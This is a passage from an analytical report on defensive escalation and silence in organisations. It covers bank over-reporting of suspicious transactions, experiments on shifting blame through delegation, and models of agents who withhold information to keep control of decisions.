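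Charging a fee for each report gives a bank less reason to look for suspicious transactions, so the minimum fine in the software example rises from 162 to 194. The government would have to set the fee and the fine together. It could return the fees to the banking industry, provided that a bank's share did not depend on how many reports it filed. Some banks would still lose money, since the ten largest filers produced about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

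He also suggests a safe harbour, under which supervisors would promise not to fine a bank for some period if it had a good reporting record. This would remove the pressure to over-report, but also the bank's reason to look for suspicious transactions, unless supervisors had some other way of checking that it was still doing so.

### The American record from 1996 to 2004

Takáts compared these predictions with what happened in the United States after SAR filing began. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and the fines FinCEN itself imposed for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Deposit-taking institutions increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the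 amount of laundering hardly changed.

The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the mechanism. The data cover one country for less than a decade, during which the law, the technology and prosecutors' priorities all changed. The count of prosecutions includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it would omit a case in which a SAR helped to convict someone of drug dealing. The figures also do not directly measure whether the average report became less informative.

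FinCEN's statements at the time are better evidence, because it received the reports. In 2005 it warned that banks seemed increasingly convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". It called this defensive filing and expected it to harm investigators' work. Defensive filing is an example of what this report calls defensive escalation.

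### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

Dutch banks also report on vague grounds, but they have much less to fear. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared the two countries. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and the chance of any fine was almost nil. Of the 371 cases that reached the public prosecutor between 2002 and 2007, three quarters ended in a fine of €175 to €11,250.

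Until 2005 the Dutch relied on fixed criteria, and they filed about three and a half times as many reports per inhabitant as the Americans. They then kept some of the fixed criteria but also asked firms to report any transaction they had reason to connect with laundering or terrorism. Reports from everyone except money-transfer firms halved, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Banks based 94% of their reports on the new, subjective criterion. The Dutch authorities judged nearly half of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious, compared with 7% of those from dealers in cars, ships and diamonds.

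The halving is less impressive than it looks, partly because it excludes money-transfer firms, which filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, mainly because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the duty to report. The new list also raised one of the fixed thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced their reports regardless of what they thought about fines. Convictions may have risen partly because the Netherlands made laundering an offence in its own right in 2001, and such cases take time to reach court.

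Dutch fines did not fall in 2005 either, so they cannot explain a change that began then. Comparing the countries is more useful than comparing years, because it separates two possible causes of over-reporting, vague grounds and heavy fines. Both countries asked banks to use their judgement on vague grounds. In the United States, where the fines were heavy, filings by deposit-taking institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Vagueness alone does not seem to make banks over-report. This supports Takáts, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

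One of those differences is how reports are handled after they arrive. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and a government unit then decides which are suspicious by checking them against police files, tax records and other data. If someone with a very low income buys expensive jewellery, the unit can see both facts. The government recovers some of the information that a crude report leaves out, but its citizens lose some privacy.

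Unger and van Waarden accept that lower fines might help but doubt that the United States could adopt them. American law relies on severe penalties and lawsuits in many areas besides banking, and firms have learned to protect themselves by following every rule to the letter. Dutch regulators traditionally prefer to advise and persuade, and they drew up the 2005 list with the trade associations of the firms that would have to use it.

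### More reports in Italy, but no worse

If banks already report too much, more pressure should mostly add poor reports. Italian data allow a more direct test of this, because the authority that receives the reports rates each one's risk from 0 to 5. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. They matched inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and compared how each group's reports changed.

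After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports, or 3.6 more per quarter. The authority rated roughly half of the extra reports as high-risk (3 or above), the same proportion as among reports in general. The increase came almost entirely from inspections that led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Other inspections had no clear effect on the number of reports.

By the banks' own risk ratings, their reports had improved, with the share rated high-risk rising by about seven percentage points. The authority's ratings showed no significant change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have looked harder and sincerely seen more risk, or may have wanted to give that impression.

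Supervisors did not choose banks at random, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the data. If supervisors picked banks whose reporting was about to rise anyway, the study's estimate would include an increase that the inspections did not cause. The two groups had followed similar trends in the quarters before the inspections, which gives some reassurance.

Even if the estimate is right, it is consistent with Takáts's model, in which a stronger threat improves reporting until the bank is diligent enough and harms it only after that. The Italian banks seem to have still been under-reporting. Half of the quarterly figures in the data are two reports or fewer, and many are zero. If the banks had merely lowered their thresholds, they would have added cases less suspicious than those they already reported, and the average quality should have fallen. It did not fall, which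 suggests that the banks also looked harder for suspicious transactions.

This may be because a fine for missed laundering depends on whether a particular transaction turned out badly, while an inspector can examine how the bank monitors its customers and ask why it did not report a given case. Gara and colleagues cite a model by Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro in which the best fine is lower when a supervisor assesses the bank's effort in this way. The two tasks that the government in Takáts's model tried to perform with one fine would then each have their own instrument.

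The study measures the risk of each report, but not whether investigators had time to deal with 18% more of them. An office that can read only a fixed number of reports gains little from receiving more, even if the share of good ones stays constant.

### American reporting today

SAR filings in the United States rose each year from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million, about 13,000 a day, in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These totals include reports from casinos, money-transfer firms and others. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million in calendar year 2025, 7.7% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). That is more than three times the figure for deposit-taking institutions in 2007. Penalties have also grown. FinCEN imposed over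 $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, in only three cases.

Payments and fraud have also increased, so the growth does not prove that banks over-report. Investigators do use the reports. Of about 1,400 users who answered a FinCEN survey, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, although FinCEN warns that response rates were low. But investigators often use the reports in cases that began some other way, whereas the government in Takáts's model relies on them to decide where to start. In fiscal 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, searched the data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened had begun with a filing from a bank or other firm.

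An investigator who already has a suspect can search the reports by name, so over-reporting wastes the banks' time and intrudes on their customers but hardly hinders the search. It does far more damage when investigators are looking for suspects they do not yet know about. FinCEN's table for five FBI programmes shows that about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or 0.4%, named people under investigation. This is a lower limit on the reports' value, because other agencies also use them and some become useful only years later. Still, most SARs probably never lead anyone to a criminal.

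In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to change how supervisors judge banks. According to its summary, the change would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains the part that comes closest to Takáts's advice. A bank that failed to set up a proper programme against laundering would face the same enforcement as before, but a bank that had one would generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures" to carry it out. In the model's terms, this would reduce the penalty for missing a single launderer while keeping a penalty for not looking, which is roughly what a government should want if it can observe whether banks are looking.

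The Federal Reserve, which supervises many of the same banks, proposed matching rules in July. Both sets of rules were still proposals when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) reviewed them in late October. In September the regulators also reminded banks that they may ask a customer about the source of funds or the purpose of a transaction, as long as they do not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. A bank that asks can sometimes resolve a doubt without reporting it to the government.

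The proposed rule does not revise the requirements for SARs themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out, so banks would still file on the same vague grounds and pay no fee for needless reports. They also have recent reason to be cautious, because in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the largest penalty it has ever imposed on a broker-dealer. How much defensive filing declines will depend on whether banks believe that supervisors will forgive an honest failure to report a suspicious transaction.

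## Passing a decision to someone else to avoid blame

Takáts's banks report too much because the government fines them for failing to report, but an agent can have the same motive without a fine. If people blame whoever made a decision that went wrong, an agent can protect himself by passing the decision to someone else.

Political scientists have studied this mainly in governments. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians may keep a divisive question off the agenda, blame someone else, switch to the popular side or leave the decision to others.

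Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) groups the ways officials avoid blame by what they manipulate. They can change how they present events to the public. They can reorganise so that someone else holds the risky task, or adopt fixed procedures and later say they followed them. Escalation changes who holds the task, but it can also become a procedure. If the building firm has a rule that any invoice above the quote goes to the owner, the bookkeeper who refers the timber invoice is protected from blame in two ways, because the owner made the decision and he only followed the rule. Hood thinks blame has some value, since it can help establish who is responsible for what.

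It is hard to measure how much blame people avoid this way in real organisations, because an official who passes a decision to someone else may also lack the time or expertise to make it.

### An experiment on delegation and punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, designed an experiment without those other reasons for delegating. Students in Zurich formed groups of four and divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, whom economists call the dictator, could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair split, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for the other two, the receivers. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. This delegate knew no more than the dictator and stood to gain just as much from the unfair split, so delegation had no practical use.

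The computer then picked one receiver, who could give up 1 point to take a total of up to 7 points from the other players, split among them in any way. Every receiver had to say in advance what they would do in each possible case.

Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split. When the dictator delegated and the delegate chose it, they took only 1.31 from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. The dictator and delegate together lost about the same amount without delegation (5.0 points) as with it (5.3), so delegating shifted punishment to the delegate without reducing the total. If the delegate chose the fair split, the dictator lost only 0.24 points, although he had delegated in both cases.

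Many dictators seem to have expected this. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of dictators delegated and 66% chose the unfair split themselves. When receivers could punish, 56% delegated and only 17% chose the unfair split. The share who chose the fair split themselves rose much less, from 17% to 28%. Since the two groups differed only in whether punishment was possible, this is good evidence that dictators delegated to avoid it, even with just 35 dictators in one group and 36 in the other. (The few who delegated when nobody could punish them may have wanted to avoid feeling greedy.)

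Delegation was also the most profitable choice. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points,

compared with 4.73 from choosing the unfair split and 4.80 from choosing the fair one.

This hardly hurt the receivers, because the threat of punishment moved to the delegates, most of whom chose fairly. Groups ended up with the fair split 61% of the time, compared with 63% in a version that allowed punishment but no delegation.

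Bartling and Fischbacher also ran three variants. In one, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split with probability 0.4. In another, the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate, but not choose the unfair split directly. The third repeated the original game for ten rounds, with new groups each round.

| Version | Taken from a dictator who chose unfairly | Taken from a dictator who delegated, after an unfair result | Taken from the second player, after the same result | Dictators who delegated |
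|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 56% |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 39% |
| No direct unfair choice | not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 59% |

Dictators who used the die escaped about a third of the punishment, while those who delegated to a person escaped more than two thirds. Some receivers evidently thought it was less bad to leave the decision to chance than to choose the unfair split, but they had nobody else to punish.

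In the ten-round version, receivers did not punish dictators who delegated any more harshly as they gained experience. Dictators delegated 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five. Delegating earned them 6.08 points on average, compared with 5.82 for choosing the unfair split, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the original punishment game online with American students and found the same pattern, so the result is not specific to the Zurich laboratory where the game was first run.

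### How the receivers divided the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold a player responsible to the extent that his move made the bad result more likely. To apply this, they needed to know what people expected the players to do, so they asked 32 other students to guess. On average, these students thought that 49% of dictators would delegate, that 38% of the rest would choose the unfair split, and that 34% of delegates would choose it. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is therefore

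0.51 × 0.38 + 0.49 × 0.34 = 0.36.

If the dictator delegates, the chance of the unfair split falls slightly, to 0.34. If the delegate then chooses that split, the chance rises to 1. On these figures, the delegate bears all of the responsibility. When Bartling and Fischbacher repeated the calculation using each student's own guesses, the delegate's share averaged 98%.

This measure of responsibility accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were and 21% for a measure of how unequal the result was. But the responsibility measure underestimates the punishment of dictators who delegate. They received a quarter of the punishment after an unfair result, although the measure assigns them only 2% of the responsibility.

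If people judge a bookkeeper in this way, a pointless referral protects him almost completely. If he and the owner are equally likely to misjudge an invoice, referring it leaves the chance of an error unchanged, so he bears no responsibility if she gets it wrong. Now suppose that he would be wrong 5% of the time and she would be wrong 10% of the time. To an observer who expected him to settle the matter, his referral raises the chance of an error from 5% to 10%, and her mistake raises it from 10% to 100%. He would bear only about 5% of the responsibility, even though his referral doubled the chance of an error. It is uncertain how well this applies to mistakes, because the students in Zurich were judging selfish choices.

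### A question that helps only the agent

In the bookkeeper's original formula, a referral frees him from the whole penalty, but the experiment suggests that some of it remains. Suppose, for example, that he loses 4.27 when he makes an error himself and 1.31 when he refers the matter and the owner makes the error. Suppose also that the owner has no information that he lacks, so they are each wrong with the same probability p.

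The owner then gains nothing from being asked, whatever the value of p. She loses pH on average whether he settles the matter or refers it to her, and if he refers it she also loses A, the value of the attention she spends on it.

For the bookkeeper, silence costs 4.27p and a referral costs 1.31p + E + V, where E is the effort of asking and V is the value he puts on deciding for himself. He therefore refers when

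p > (E + V)/(4.27 − 1.31) = (E + V)/2.96.

With E = 0.1 and V = 0, he refers every decision whose chance of error, p, is above 3.4%. This escalation is purely defensive, because the referral only lowers his expected penalty, by 2.96p.

Suppose there are a hundred invoices, each with a 10% chance of error, and A = 1 and H = 20 as before. If the bookkeeper settles them all, there are ten errors, and the owner loses 200 while he loses 42.7. If he refers them all, there are still ten errors, but the owner loses 300 because she also has to answer a hundred questions. The bookkeeper's loss falls to 23.1, with 13.1 from blame and 10 from effort. He would be better off referring the invoices even if the owner got 24 of them wrong.

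Charging him for each question would help less here than it did when the owner always decided correctly. A charge of 0.2 is just enough to stop him from referring an invoice with a 10% chance of error when she knows no more than he does. But it also stops him from referring an invoice with a 6% chance of error that she would want to see and would certainly judge correctly.

The owner could instead give him the same penalty for a wrong decision whether he made it himself or referred it to her. He would then gain from asking only if she was more likely to be right than he was, so he would stop asking just to avoid blame. But she would have to blame him for her own mistakes, and the receivers in Zurich were mostly unwilling to punish one player for another's choice.

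### Handing over the choice or only the announcement

People can shift blame even onto someone who has no way of producing a good result. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) changed the experiment so that a delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers still took less from dictators who delegated than from those who chose an unfair split themselves, and the dictators who delegated earned more. Receivers also took more from the delegate than they did when the dictator chose for himself, but not when the delegate could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits.

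The delegate therefore has to make some choice to attract the blame, but it need not be one that could have helped anyone. This makes it more plausible that agents escalate decisions purely to avoid blame. An owner who approves an invoice without knowing anything about timber is in a similar position, and so may be a person who approves an AI's actions without being able to check them.

Having someone else announce a decision is much less effective at avoiding blame than having them make it. In *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), an experiment with 868 participants in Barcelona and Valencia, the dictator always chose the split, but a spokesperson sometimes told the receivers about it. In the versions that let receivers punish the two players separately, 45% of receivers paid to punish someone after an unfair split when the dictator announced it, and 66% when the spokesperson did.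 On average they took €1.58 from the dictator and €1.14 from the spokesperson, so the dictator still lost more.

Garofalo and Rott attribute the rise to what the messengers said. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two prepared messages, one expressing regret and the other explaining that the decision maker needed the money. In the version with separate punishment where dictators could choose who would speak, every dictator who announced an unfair split explained the need, and every spokesperson expressed regret. Across all the versions with separate punishment, 70% of receivers punished someone after a message of regret and 44% after an explanation of need. When Garofalo and Rott compared cases with the same message, who delivered it made no significant difference.

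They think receivers saw the regret as an attempt to dodge blame. In support of this, the two messages led to almost the same rate of punishment (55% and 52%) when receivers had to take equal amounts from both players, which left no blame to dodge. But only eight receivers heard regret from a dictator in the versions where receivers could punish each player separately, so the experiment cannot clearly distinguish the effect of the message from the effect of who sent it.

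Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, also found that visibly dodging blame can backfire. In their survey experiments, elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they came across as better leaders. These politicians were talking about blame after things had gone wrong, which falls under Hood's category of presentation. An agent who passes a decision to someone else beforehand has a stronger defence, because he did not make it.

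### From the laboratory to an office

The dictators in Zurich passed their decision to a player whose interests matched their own, and the receivers, who handed out the punishment, had no part in that exchange. The bookkeeper passes his decision to the owner, who would bear the loss and also assign the blame. If she approves a bad invoice, she can hardly claim that he did it, but she may resent being asked. She also deals with him every day and will notice if he never decides anything, whereas the receivers met a given dictator once, or at most a few times without knowing it.

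The experiment is therefore a closer match for larger organisations, where someone outside the exchange assigns blame. A department head who refers a decision to a director may be worried about blame from the board or the newspapers. Some evidence suggests that officials pass decisions upward on a large scale. In *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, Hajnal (2005) describes public managers in Hungary's central government who avoided making decisions and pushed them to ever higher levels, and he proposes that this was an important source of the government's poor performance. But his case study was preliminary, and managers may push decisions upward because they lack the authority to make them as well as from fear of blame.

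The experiment also does not test decisions where the right choice is unclear. All the participants in Zurich could see which split was fair, and a delegate who chose the unfair one did so for his own gain. An owner who misjudges an invoice gains nothing and means no harm, so observers may blame her less than the receivers blamed the delegates. It is hard to say whether they would blame the bookkeeper more as a result.

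A real agent may also lose credit by referring a decision. Argenton and colleagues tested this with a version of the game in which receivers could give the other players points instead of taking points away. Dictators received more when they chose the fair split themselves than when a delegate chose it. Even a little credit can matter, because most decisions turn out well. If the bookkeeper earned 0.1 for every invoice he settled correctly, his threshold for a purely defensive referral would rise from 3.4% to 6.5%.

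Many agents get no such credit. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when it showed poor results. This resembles the negativity bias Weaver attributed to voters, and it leaves public managers with little to gain from making decisions themselves.

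The best figures on how often managers protect themselves come from Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"). They surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as choosing an option that protects the manager over the one that is best for the organisation, and asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one, and 17% reported that at least half were defensive.

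These figures depend on what managers were willing to admit. Artinger and colleagues think the true numbers are probably higher, since people tend to under-report such things even when anonymous. Managers at each level also had to forward the invitation to the level below, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have done so. But the figures could also be too high, because "a defensive component" is a loose phrase that a manager could apply to a decision he would have made anyway.

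A larger problem is that the survey did not ask about referrals. Of the 298 relevant examples managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior member of staff who was harming the team, because moving him would have meant a confrontation. Another hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it. None of the examples Artinger and colleagues quote involves referring a question upward, and in several of them the manager protected himself by keeping quiet. The 2.5 in ten therefore measures how common the motive is and cannot be used as a rate of defensive escalation.

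Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from failures rather than find someone to blame. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and the same manager gave both answers, so unhappiness at work may have made both gloomier. A later experiment provides firmer evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation hypothetical scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when a scenario described both a team where it was unsafe to speak up and a leader who was not open and genuine. Either a safe team or a genuine leader was enough to prevent the increase.

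A team that looks for culprits does not necessarily refer more decisions. One statement in the German survey's measure of a team's attitude to failure was that anyone who makes an error "would be well advised to hide it". If colleagues also think less of people who ask for help, people in such a team have reason to fear asking as well as being wrong. Suppose this raises the bookkeeper's E from 0.1 to 0.5. His threshold then rises from 3.4% to 17%, and he will keep quiet about many of the invoices he used to refer, including some that the owner would have judged better than he can.

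## Staying silent to keep control of a decision

Doctors in training face the same choice as the bookkeeper, with far more at stake. A junior doctor who is unsure about a patient at night can call a senior colleague or decide alone. The call may help the patient, but the senior doctor may take over and may think less of the junior for asking.

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, studied how trainees make this choice in three teaching hospitals in a Canadian city. They watched teams in internal and emergency medicine at work for 216 hours and briefly interviewed team members afterwards. They also held 36 longer interviews, using videotaped scenes to draw out influences that people might not have thought to mention. Trainees were more willing to ask when a problem was serious or beyond their competence. They weighed this against their wish to work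 independently and their fear that asking too often would damage their credibility. Some took their questions to nurses or fellow trainees, who had less power over them. Interviews like these can uncover motives, but they cannot show how often trainees fail to call when they should, or how many patients suffer as a result.

The later review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* also reports that trainees worry that if they ask an inappropriate question, they will lose trust, autonomy or reputation, get a bad evaluation, or look worse than their peers. Senior doctors discourage calls by being intolerant, mentioning how busy they are, or complaining about earlier calls. This may affect trainees' decisions only when it is unclear whether they should call, as the bookkeeper's formula predicts. If the penalty for a silent error is 10 and a bad-tempered senior raises the burden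 of asking from 0.5 to 1, the referral threshold rises from 5% to 10%. A trainee with a 30% chance of being wrong still calls, and one with a 2% chance still doesn't.

People may stay silent because they expect poor advice, whether or not they want to keep control of the decision. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt*, held focus groups with trainee general practitioners in Australia and found that a supervisor's credibility influenced whether trainees asked for help.

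### Formal and real authority

Trainees are right to connect asking for help with losing autonomy, because a call gives the senior doctor the facts she needs to overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this connection. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her agent. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

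Suppose the building firm needs a subcontractor. One of the dozens available would suit the owner best and another would suit the site manager best, but most are so bad that neither would pick one at random. Each can investigate, and will learn either everything about all the subcontractors or nothing. Compared with hiring nobody, each gains 30 from their own favourite, and the owner gains 25 from the manager's favourite. To have a chance m of learning everything, the manager must put in effort that lowers his payoff by 25m². The same formula applies to the owner.

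If the owner finds out for herself, she hires her own favourite, and the manager's investigation was a waste of effort. It pays off only when she has learned nothing and has to rely on him. If k is the chance that she finds out, his investigation earns him 30m(1 − k) on average, less its cost, so his best choice is

m = 0.6(1 − k).

If he could not be overruled, he would work hard enough to have a 60% chance of finding out. In equilibrium, he works only hard enough for a 34% chance, and the owner has a 43% chance.

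The owner might therefore prefer to know less. Once we allow for the manager's response, her expected gain is 15 − 10k², which reaches its maximum of 15 when k is zero. In equilibrium she gains about 13.2, so she would do better if she could commit to never investigating. But the manager has no reason to believe such a promise, because if he believed it and worked hard enough to have a 60% chance of success, she would gain by investigating hard enough to have a 30% chance herself.

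Aghion and Tirole suggest that overwork can make the promise believable, because an owner with many managers to supervise has little time to investigate what each is doing. In their model, a firm should always take on more managers than its owner can comfortably supervise. The last manager takes up attention worth more than what he earns for the firm directly, but his presence gives the others more freedom, so they work harder.

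The owner gains less from ignorance when she and the manager disagree more. If the manager's favourite were worth only 10 to the owner, her equilibrium chance of finding out would be 55%, and she would want to reduce it only to 47%. The argument also holds only if nobody knows the right decision in advance. Where everyone knows what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, closer checks improve an agent's behaviour.

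### Why the agent keeps quiet

The manager may also know something that would make the owner's investigation easier, such as which three subcontractors are worth considering. Suppose the owner is busy and has only a one in six chance of finding out which subcontractor is best for her, and that this hint would raise her chance to one in two. Suppose too that her favourite is worth 10 to the manager, while his own favourite is worth 30 to him.

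If he keeps quiet, he works hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding out, and his expected gain is

10 × 1/6 + 30 × 5/6 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5² = 7.9.

If he tells her, it pays him to aim for only a 30% chance, and his expected gain is

10 × 1/2 + 30 × 1/2 × 0.3 − 25 × 0.3² = 7.25.

He therefore says nothing, although giving the hint would have taken him no effort. If her favourite were worth 25 to him, he would gain 14.75 by speaking and 10.4 by keeping quiet, so he would tell her.

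Aghion and Tirole's general condition compares the value to the agent of the principal's favourite option, as a fraction of the value of his own, with his chance of finding out for himself. He wants her to know more only if the fraction is larger. In the example, the fraction is a third and his chance is a half, so he keeps quiet. For a given conflict of interest, a better-informed agent therefore has more reason to withhold what he knows, because he is more likely to get his own way if the principal stays ignorant.

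Giving the manager formal authority removes this reason for silence, because the owner can no longer overrule him. If he learns nothing, he can use whatever she has found, so in the basic model he always gains when she is better informed. But if telling her takes some effort, a manager who expects to find the answer himself may not bother. In that case, the owner may hear more by keeping formal authority, provided their aims are close enough.

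A principal can't easily tell from her own records whether an agent is staying silent to keep control of a decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves. If an owner rarely overrules her manager, he may agree with her, or he may mention only what he expects her to accept.

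### What people will pay to keep control

The manager in this model keeps quiet only because he wants a different subcontractor. If people also value control for its own sake, an agent may stay silent even when he and the principal want the same thing.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a game, mostly with students in Zurich. Pairs of participants saw 36 cards on a screen. One card lay face up and gave each of them 10 points. Among the cards lying face down, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the other 33 were worth nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the agent. Both then chose how much effort to spend on learning what the cards were, and whoever lacked the right to choose could recommend one. They played ten rounds, with new partners drawn at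 random each time. (The numbers in the subcontractor example come from this game, after subtracting the 10 points for the safe card.)

Each player's own favourite was worth 40 points to them, and the other player's was worth 20 or 35, depending on the version. The principal should have kept control when the agent's favourite gave her 20 points and delegated when it gave her 35. In the latter case, the theory predicted that she would earn 24.0 or 25.6 points by delegating and 23.3 by keeping control, but principals delegated only about 40% of the time. Their expectations of how hard the agents would work were reasonable, so pessimism about the agents' effort does not explain their reluctance to delegate.

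Being overruled seems to explain part of the reluctance to delegate. A principal who had delegated sometimes learned which card was best for her, then saw the agent choose his own favourite instead. She earned as much from his choice as a principal who had learned nothing, but was significantly less likely to delegate in the next round. In another version, a principal who delegated never learned which card was best for her, so the agent could not overrule her. Principals delegated more often in that version, even though delegation was less profitable.

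Between 30% and 50% of players without the right to choose, depending on the version, made no effort to learn the cards. Yet an agent had to give up only 0.06 points for a 5% chance of learning them, and that chance was worth about 0.8 points when the principal had a 45% chance of learning them herself. Agents who give up in this way under-report without hiding anything, because they never learn what the principal would have wanted to hear.

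Fehr and colleagues think that many players were trying to avoid regret. A player who delegates, learns the answer and is then overruled will wish she had kept control, but she has less to regret if she never learns the answer. Trying to avoid regret would explain both the reluctance to delegate and the lack of effort, but it makes it harder to tell whether players valued control itself or just feared this regret.

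Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran an experiment to measure the value of control more directly. Each principal chose how much effort to put in if she kept the decision, and stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would rather delegate. At that level she was, by her own account, indifferent between the two options, each of which amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. Later, the same people stated the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each lottery, this time with no decision to keep or delegate.

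On average, they valued the lottery from delegation about 17% more highly than the other. If they had cared only about the prizes, they would have valued the two equally. They had therefore insisted on a better lottery in return for giving up the decision.

This design rules out several other explanations. Principals had set the minimum effort themselves, so an expectation that the agent would be lazy could not explain why they kept control. A dislike of risk would have affected their choices in both parts of the experiment, so it could not explain the gap between them. Concern for the other player could not explain the gap either, because the lotteries in the second part also paid another participant.

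People might value control because they dislike interference, because they enjoy power over others or because they want to rely on themselves. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) separated these motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control, but of the three motives, only self-reliance significantly explained it.

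In all these experiments, the person reluctant to give up control held the formal right to decide. A bookkeeper who keeps quiet about an invoice is protecting real authority instead, and he may feel less entitled to it. But when he refers a decision to the owner, he gives up control just as a principal does by delegating. If he reacts as the principals in Zurich did, he will tell the owner about fewer invoices after the owner overrules him on one.

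How a premium of 17% affects his reporting depends on how much the decision is worth to him. Suppose that deciding about an invoice is worth 1 to him, so that V, the value he puts on keeping the decision, is 0.17. With a penalty of 10 and an effort of 0.1, his threshold rises from 1% to 2.7%, which is closer to the owner's 5%, so a mild taste for control makes him more useful to her. If the decision is worth 10 to him, V is 1.7 and the threshold is 18%, and he keeps quiet about many invoices she would want to see.

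### Bosses who fear reports from below

A manager who wants to keep control may also worry about what his staff tell the people above him. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, study a firm in which a worker can tell top management that she is more able than her manager. The manager might stop her from speaking, but they describe a less obvious danger, that he will avoid hiring anyone more able than he is.

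Suppose a weak manager loses his job if his unit fails. The unit succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a weak one. If workers cannot reach top management, he does better with the good worker. But suppose a good worker has a 60% chance of getting her message through, in which case the firm promotes her and dismisses him. He then keeps his job only 16% of the time with a good worker (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 20% with a weak one. With these success rates, he prefers weak workers once the chance of a message getting through exceeds one half.

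Top management may therefore learn nothing from a completely open channel, because the weak managers it should expose have hired people with nothing to report. Friebel and Raith show that a strict chain of command, in which workers speak only to their immediate boss, can be more profitable than complete openness. In their model, it always is if the firm has no control over hiring, gains nothing else from openness and gives the future no more weight than the present. Otherwise, partial or even complete openness may be best.

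Their evidence from real firms is suggestive at best. They quote management writers who warn that bosses resent subordinates who go over their heads, and they cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had staff appraise their superiors. Neither source shows that managers hire weak people for protection, and firms may avoid such appraisals for other reasons.

Instead of silencing workers, the firm in the model can fully compensate a manager for losing his job if it dismisses him after a success, so that he has no reason to fear a good worker. If managers earn too much more than workers, the payment costs the firm more than it gains from better hiring. Friebel and Raith also suggest promoting good workers into other units, so that they do not threaten their own boss.

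### Telling the motives apart

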